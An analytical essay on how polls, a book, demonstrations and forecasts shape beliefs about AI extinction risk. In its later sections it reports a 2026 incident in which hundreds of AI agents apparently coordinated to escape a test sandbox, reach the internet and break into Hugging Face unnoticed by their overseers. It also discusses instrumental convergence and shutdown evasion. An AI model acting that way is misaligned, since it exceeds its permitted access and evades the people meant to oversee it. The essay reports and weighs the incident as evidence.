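If people can support a policy without fearing the disaster it is meant to prevent, we can learn little from a poll about policy about what they think of the argument. Journalists and campaigners often treat three different opinions as one: that the risk deserves priority, that it is likely, and that it matters more than other problems.

Many people agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the one-sentence statement to this effect that AI scientists had signed that May. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any tradeoff. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*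 (2026), 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Most Americans would also like AI to develop more slowly. In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Support for stopping depends heavily on the choices offered:

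- When Public First asked for Politico whether to pause AI development or carry on, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to carry on, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).
- When Quinnipiac University Poll offered slowing down as a separate option, 47% took it and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
- Very few people wanted to stop AI completely in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), where most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

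Far fewer people think extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% said so (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Politico's September poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but a "moderate risk" could mean a 30% chance to one person and a 1% chance to another.

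Questions about concern measure something between how high a priority people give a risk and how probable they think it is. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as parents are about traffic when a child walks to school. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked in March about any technology that "will cause the end of the human race", 41% were concerned. Since AI is one technology among many, that figure should have been at least as high as Quinnipiac's. YouGov's harsher wording probably explains part of the difference, and six months of alarming news between the polls may explain some of the rest.

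AI ranks low when people weigh it against other issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in October that 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh out of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In Jain's poll, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

Jain's figures also show that voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rank it among their top two issues hardly more often than voters in general. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters.

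One of AI Impacts' readers doubted that people meant their answers, which had a median of 11%, because the world would look very different if ordinary people really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. That may be right for many of them. But others may mean it and still vote on immediate concerns such as rent, which a vote might affect, because they think extinction is centuries away or that no politician can prevent it.

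The polls also help explain why AI Impacts' participants responded best to arguments about human misuse. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many people who tell a pollster that AI could end humanity may be thinking of a terrorist or a dictator using it. If so, they accept the short argument's conclusion without needing its second and third lines, which are about systems whose goals nobody can be sure of.

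Political ideology has started to matter too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had access to the same arguments and news, so the difference may come from which politicians and executives each group heard the warnings from, and whether it trusted them.

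### The reception of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presented the case for near-certain extinction to general readers in September 2025. It reached the New York Times bestseller lists, and Wikipedia describes its reviews as mixed. The New Yorker listed it among the year's best books. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with students on their first mushroom trip.

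Marche's comparisons are about how the book sounds. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held instead that all that matters is whether the central claim is correct. Most reviewers considered both, and several found the warning more convincing than the argument for it. The headline of Transformer's *Book Review* described the book as a wake-up call that is "such a chore to read".

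Clara Collier had a more serious complaint in *More Was Possible*. She found Yudkowsky and Soares's book more up to date and accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they don't fully explain. Short versions of an argument usually have these problems. Jakub Kraus likewise thought some of the necessary steps were still open in his 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

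Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists disasters that people played down in advance, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) replied that history is also full of predicted disasters that never came, and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But he didn't dismiss the book for this, writing that a person can be overconfident and a habitual prophet of doom "and still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the argument.

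Sympathetic readers were also uneasy about the certainty. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, by the blogger thezvi, collects responses from across the field. Richard Korzekwa, who had helped with the book's launch, strongly endorsed it but still remarked on how much confidence the title conveys.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether that confidence wins the public over. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes two camps. One thinks a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. Each camp believes what it says and also thinks its own message is better publicity. The book's sales can't settle the dispute, because people who buy a book with that title have chosen to hear the blunt version, and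 nobody has tested a gentler version on a randomly chosen half of them.

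## Whether events and demonstrations persuade where arguments did not

Yudkowsky and Soares state their case bluntly, but it is still an argument, and many sceptics say they are waiting for a different kind of evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics in its eight-week debate in 2023 typically gave theoretical arguments little weight, but said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. Several striking events have happened since, so we can begin to check how people respond to them.

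### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Yoshua Bengio knew the argument for years before it worried him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its reasoning about misalignment. The book made him more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was good for the world. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and his laboratory's systems were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

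When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. But within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mainly with more computing power and data, without any new principle. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He signed the open letter asking for a pause, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

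ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind about when AI would match people, which is close to the first line of the short argument, even though it hadn't tried to escape or deceive anyone. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, and a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. Their estimate of a catastrophe from AI that arrives in that period is 1%. If they raise the chance of arrival to 90%, the estimate becomes 9%, even though their opinion of alignment hasn't changed. Russell's book had already given Bengio reasons to worry about human-level AI, and ChatGPT made them urgent.

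Geoffrey Hinton also said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that AI might be a much better form of intelligence than ours, and that if so, it would replace us.

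Explaining a joke isn't threatening in itself, and Hinton needed several more steps to get from there to the end of humanity. Brown reports some of them in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Many copies of a digital system can run at once, and whatever one copy learns, the others can have immediately, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching. Hinton also expected that a system able to set its own sub-goals would soon discover that control helps with nearly every other goal. Omohundro and Bostrom had described this idea, called instrumental convergence, years earlier. So the AI's explanation of a joke persuaded Hinton that the argument's first line was true, and he relied on familiar arguments for the rest.

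These accounts may be unreliable, because people don't always know what persuaded them. Bengio warns that he may be as prone to confirmation bias as his opponents. He also says it was painful to think that his life's work might be destructive, and that people tend to push such thoughts away. If avoiding the thought was part of what held him back, Russell could not have persuaded him just by arguing better.

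Yann LeCun saw the same systems and didn't become worried. Surveys suggest that most researchers reacted less strongly than Hinton and Bengio did. Portfolio reports when researchers in AI Impacts' surveys thought machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2059, but was 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, however, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023.

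The typical researcher therefore expected powerful AI 12 years sooner than before but didn't think it more dangerous. In the next survey, in December 2024, the expected date was another five years earlier and the median risk estimate had risen to 10%. Different researchers answered each time, so the surveys don't show whether individuals changed their minds. The results suggest that a demonstration of ability can change what people expect AI to do much faster than it changes how much they fear it.

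Events can also make people less worried. In the institute's study, one concerned participant cut their estimate from 60% to 30% in the spring of 2023, partly because leading figures had begun to take the danger seriously in public. Two others made smaller cuts for similar reasons, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, and none of the three became a sceptic. But when the institute asked about particular policies, the concerned participants often hadn't expected them to make much difference. If people are bad at predicting how they will react to good news, the same may be true of bad news.

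### What sceptics said would move them

The median sceptic in that study started at about 0.1%. The table compares some of the events they considered with what had happened by late October 2026.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median estimate if it happens | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the larger one killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage | 1.3% | No reports of anything on this scale |
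| Independent testers find that leading systems can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | Agents have got out of a test and broken into a company, which is only part of this |
| AI intentionally changes the result of an election without human direction | About 1% | No reports of this |
| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a security breach kills or injures at least 100 people | 0.12% | Agents have carried out a serious attack, but that doesn't meet either condition |

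Even the worst of these events would leave the median sceptic almost 99% sure that AI won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to move from 0.1% to 20%, where the median concerned participant ended up. The sceptics' own answers imply a ratio of about 13 for each of the two disasters and about 10 for the testers' finding. If one of the disasters and the finding both happened, and were independent evidence, they would bring the sceptic to about 12%. In practice they would overlap, since an AI that had killed 100,000 people could probably evade shutdown too. So the sceptics did expect demonstrations to move them, but no single event in the table would bring them to the concerned group's 20%.

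Events so far are closest to the cyberattacks in the last row, which the participants thought least important. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 21% whether or not those attacks happened, and the median sceptic's estimate would hardly change. The question also covered attacks by criminals using AI as a tool, so it doesn't quite fit agents that exceed their limits. Both groups thought such attacks unlikely, with median estimates of 20% among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics, so they apparently saw little connection between serious hacking and extinction.

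It isn't clear whether a disaster would raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the two disasters in the first row would raise their estimate to 37%. When the institute asked for about an hour's thought on the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. One participant said 90% and another 6%. The low answers make sense if people expect governments to act after a disaster that humanity survives.

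A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary listed several facts that favour the sceptics: nobody has built human-level AI or a technology that could kill everyone, no supply chain can run from end to end without people, and no hacker has been able to take over all the world's networked technology at once. The reader thought sceptics could cite this record without discussing any particular scenario. A successful attack on one company makes only the last item slightly less reassuring, so a sceptic who relies on the whole list has little reason to change their mind.

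### Agents that exceeded their limits

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI and METR later described gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and explained how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

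Concerned people see this as a small version of what they had predicted. The agents cooperated to go beyond the limits their developers had set, and the people in charge didn't notice. Internet access is useful for a huge range of tasks, so it is the kind of sub-goal we would expect from instrumental convergence.

Others see these incidents as ordinary security failures. LeCun told Forlini that they were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies don't understand the basics of cybersecurity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, makes a similar point in Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. He thinks that if an agent does something it shouldn't, its developers haven't tested it enough, just as a company might fail to test a car or a jet engine.

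Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, so he had more reason than most to be alarmed by the attack. He called it a turning point for cybersecurity, but according to Forbes BiH he still rejects the idea that advanced AI inevitably leads to catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI risk would also reject the idea that catastrophe is inevitable, so he may disagree with them less than it seems.

Both readings can be true of the same event. If a goat escapes through a gap in a fence, the farmer can blame the fence, and mending it may well keep the goat in. But the goat also had to look for the gap, and a cleverer goat might find one the farmer missed.

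How much the attack should change someone's estimate of AI risk depends on how much it surprised them. If OpenAI's sandboxes were as bad as LeCun says, agents would probably have escaped eventually, whether or not advanced AI will ever be catastrophic. The attack would then be little evidence either way, and LeCun would be right not to change his estimate. Someone who had assumed that leading companies could contain their own systems has more reason to reconsider.

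But LeCun's explanation weakens part of his own case. In 2019 he said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a dangerous machine without safeguards, so he was relying on developers to be competent. He now describes the safeguards at a leading AI company as "horribly designed". If he is right, the attack gives us good reason to doubt that developers will contain an AI with bad goals, even though it gives us little reason to think that AI has such goals. Forlini reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI made the same complaint about security, and considered it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

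LeCun could reply that engineers learn from such failures, as they did with early jetliners. We can partly test this by watching whether the break-outs continue as companies repair their sandboxes and agents become more capable. If they continue after competent people have rebuilt the sandboxes, bad engineering will be a less convincing explanation. If they stop, LeCun will have been right about agents at that level, though we would still have to guess about much more capable ones.

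### Changed policies and changed beliefs

Some company heads responded to the summer's events by proposing to slow down. According to Insider.gr, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was open to slowing the company's development. Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily collection of AI news, OpenAI said in October that it would no longer train its models on the live internet, citing "significant risks".

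None of this shows that Altman or Amodei now thinks extinction is more likely. Amodei gave his estimate of 25% in 2025, well before the attack. He was talking about the chance of things going "really, really badly", although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a chance of human extinction. An incident can lead people to take precautions without raising their estimate of the danger, because it reminds them of the risk and makes doing nothing look careless. Companies also have to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the sandboxes leak has reason to keep models off the internet during training, even without fearing extinction.

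People who hold the same belief can also adopt different policies, because a cautious forecast isn't the same as a cautious decision. Bengio gives the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to take every precaution.

A resignation is better evidence of belief, because the person usually gives something up. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Forlini, he wrote that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because of such fears.

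This makes it hard to dismiss all the warnings as marketing, and LeCun himself calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He attributes the fear to "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism. That might describe some people, but Bengio says ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. The distress is evidence that the fear is sincere. It doesn't show whether the fear is justified, or whether these people became more afraid after July or had already been afraid but kept quiet.

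LeCun's position hasn't changed. 박 reports that in Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. He said today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. Huang told CBS News that there was a "0%" chance of AI ending humanity by 2030, and that frightening people was irresponsible. His company sells the chips AI developers need, so he has an obvious interest in keeping people calm about AI.

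But 2030 is close, and few people expect the world to end by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, experts give a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, so Huang differs from them about 2030 by a fraction of a percentage point. Someone could agree with him about that date and still put the risk by 2100 at 20%. We therefore can't tell from his statement what he thinks about the rest of the century, or whether the attack changed his view.

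Politicians can respond to the attack without taking a position on extinction. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", according to Forlini. This is close to LeCun's reading but also resembles Gebru and Bender's demand that people hold the builders accountable instead of the machines. A politician who agrees with Bessent could support strict liability for AI companies and still consider an AI takeover science fiction.

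A break-in is also easier for a legislator to use than a probability, because it has a date, a victim and a company to question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that estimates of p(doom) are driving policy attention more than ever, although the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. But they want policymakers to remember that no validated method produced these particular numbers. The attack on Hugging Face is firmer evidence, though it is much better evidence for rules about testing and security than for any estimate of the risk of extinction.

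### Forecasts before and after the attack

To find out whether the incidents changed people's beliefs, someone would have to ask the same people the same question before and after July 2026. As of late October, nobody seems to have published such a comparison. AI Impacts' latest survey answers date from December 2024. YouGov's polls show growing worry among liberals, but the earlier figures are from 2023, so events other than the attack could explain the increase.

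According to Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters in late spring to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Their answers provide a good baseline, and asking them again would show whose estimates had changed. For now, Bloomberg mainly describes a change in attention. People who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but by September they were widely discussed again. Bloomberg still answered "probably not" to whether AI will kill us all, though it found the odds worryingly high.

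In September the institute also launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The dashboard opened about two months after the attack, too late to record its effect, but it could record the effect of the next incident. That would show how AI models respond to news, although people may respond quite differently. The institute says the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters, but neither group has a record of predicting catastrophes on this scale.

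The record of their own forecasts has also given sceptics evidence to consider. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and most of the people who were too optimistic ran AI companies. Those leaders' promises for the next six months would typically have been good forecasts for six to 18 months. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

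A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary called the failure of the case for AI risk to persuade smart people with good predictive records "an extremely strong signal" against it. This argument for scepticism is weakened because those records came mainly from other subjects, and the superforecasters have predicted recent AI progress less accurately than the experts.

But someone who misjudged how fast AI would advance isn't necessarily wrong about how dangerous it is. The sceptics in the institute's study gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If a superforecaster now expects this in 2035 instead of 2060, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 should rise, perhaps by a lot. Their estimate for 2100 may rise much less, because they already expected powerful AI by then and still thought people would survive it.
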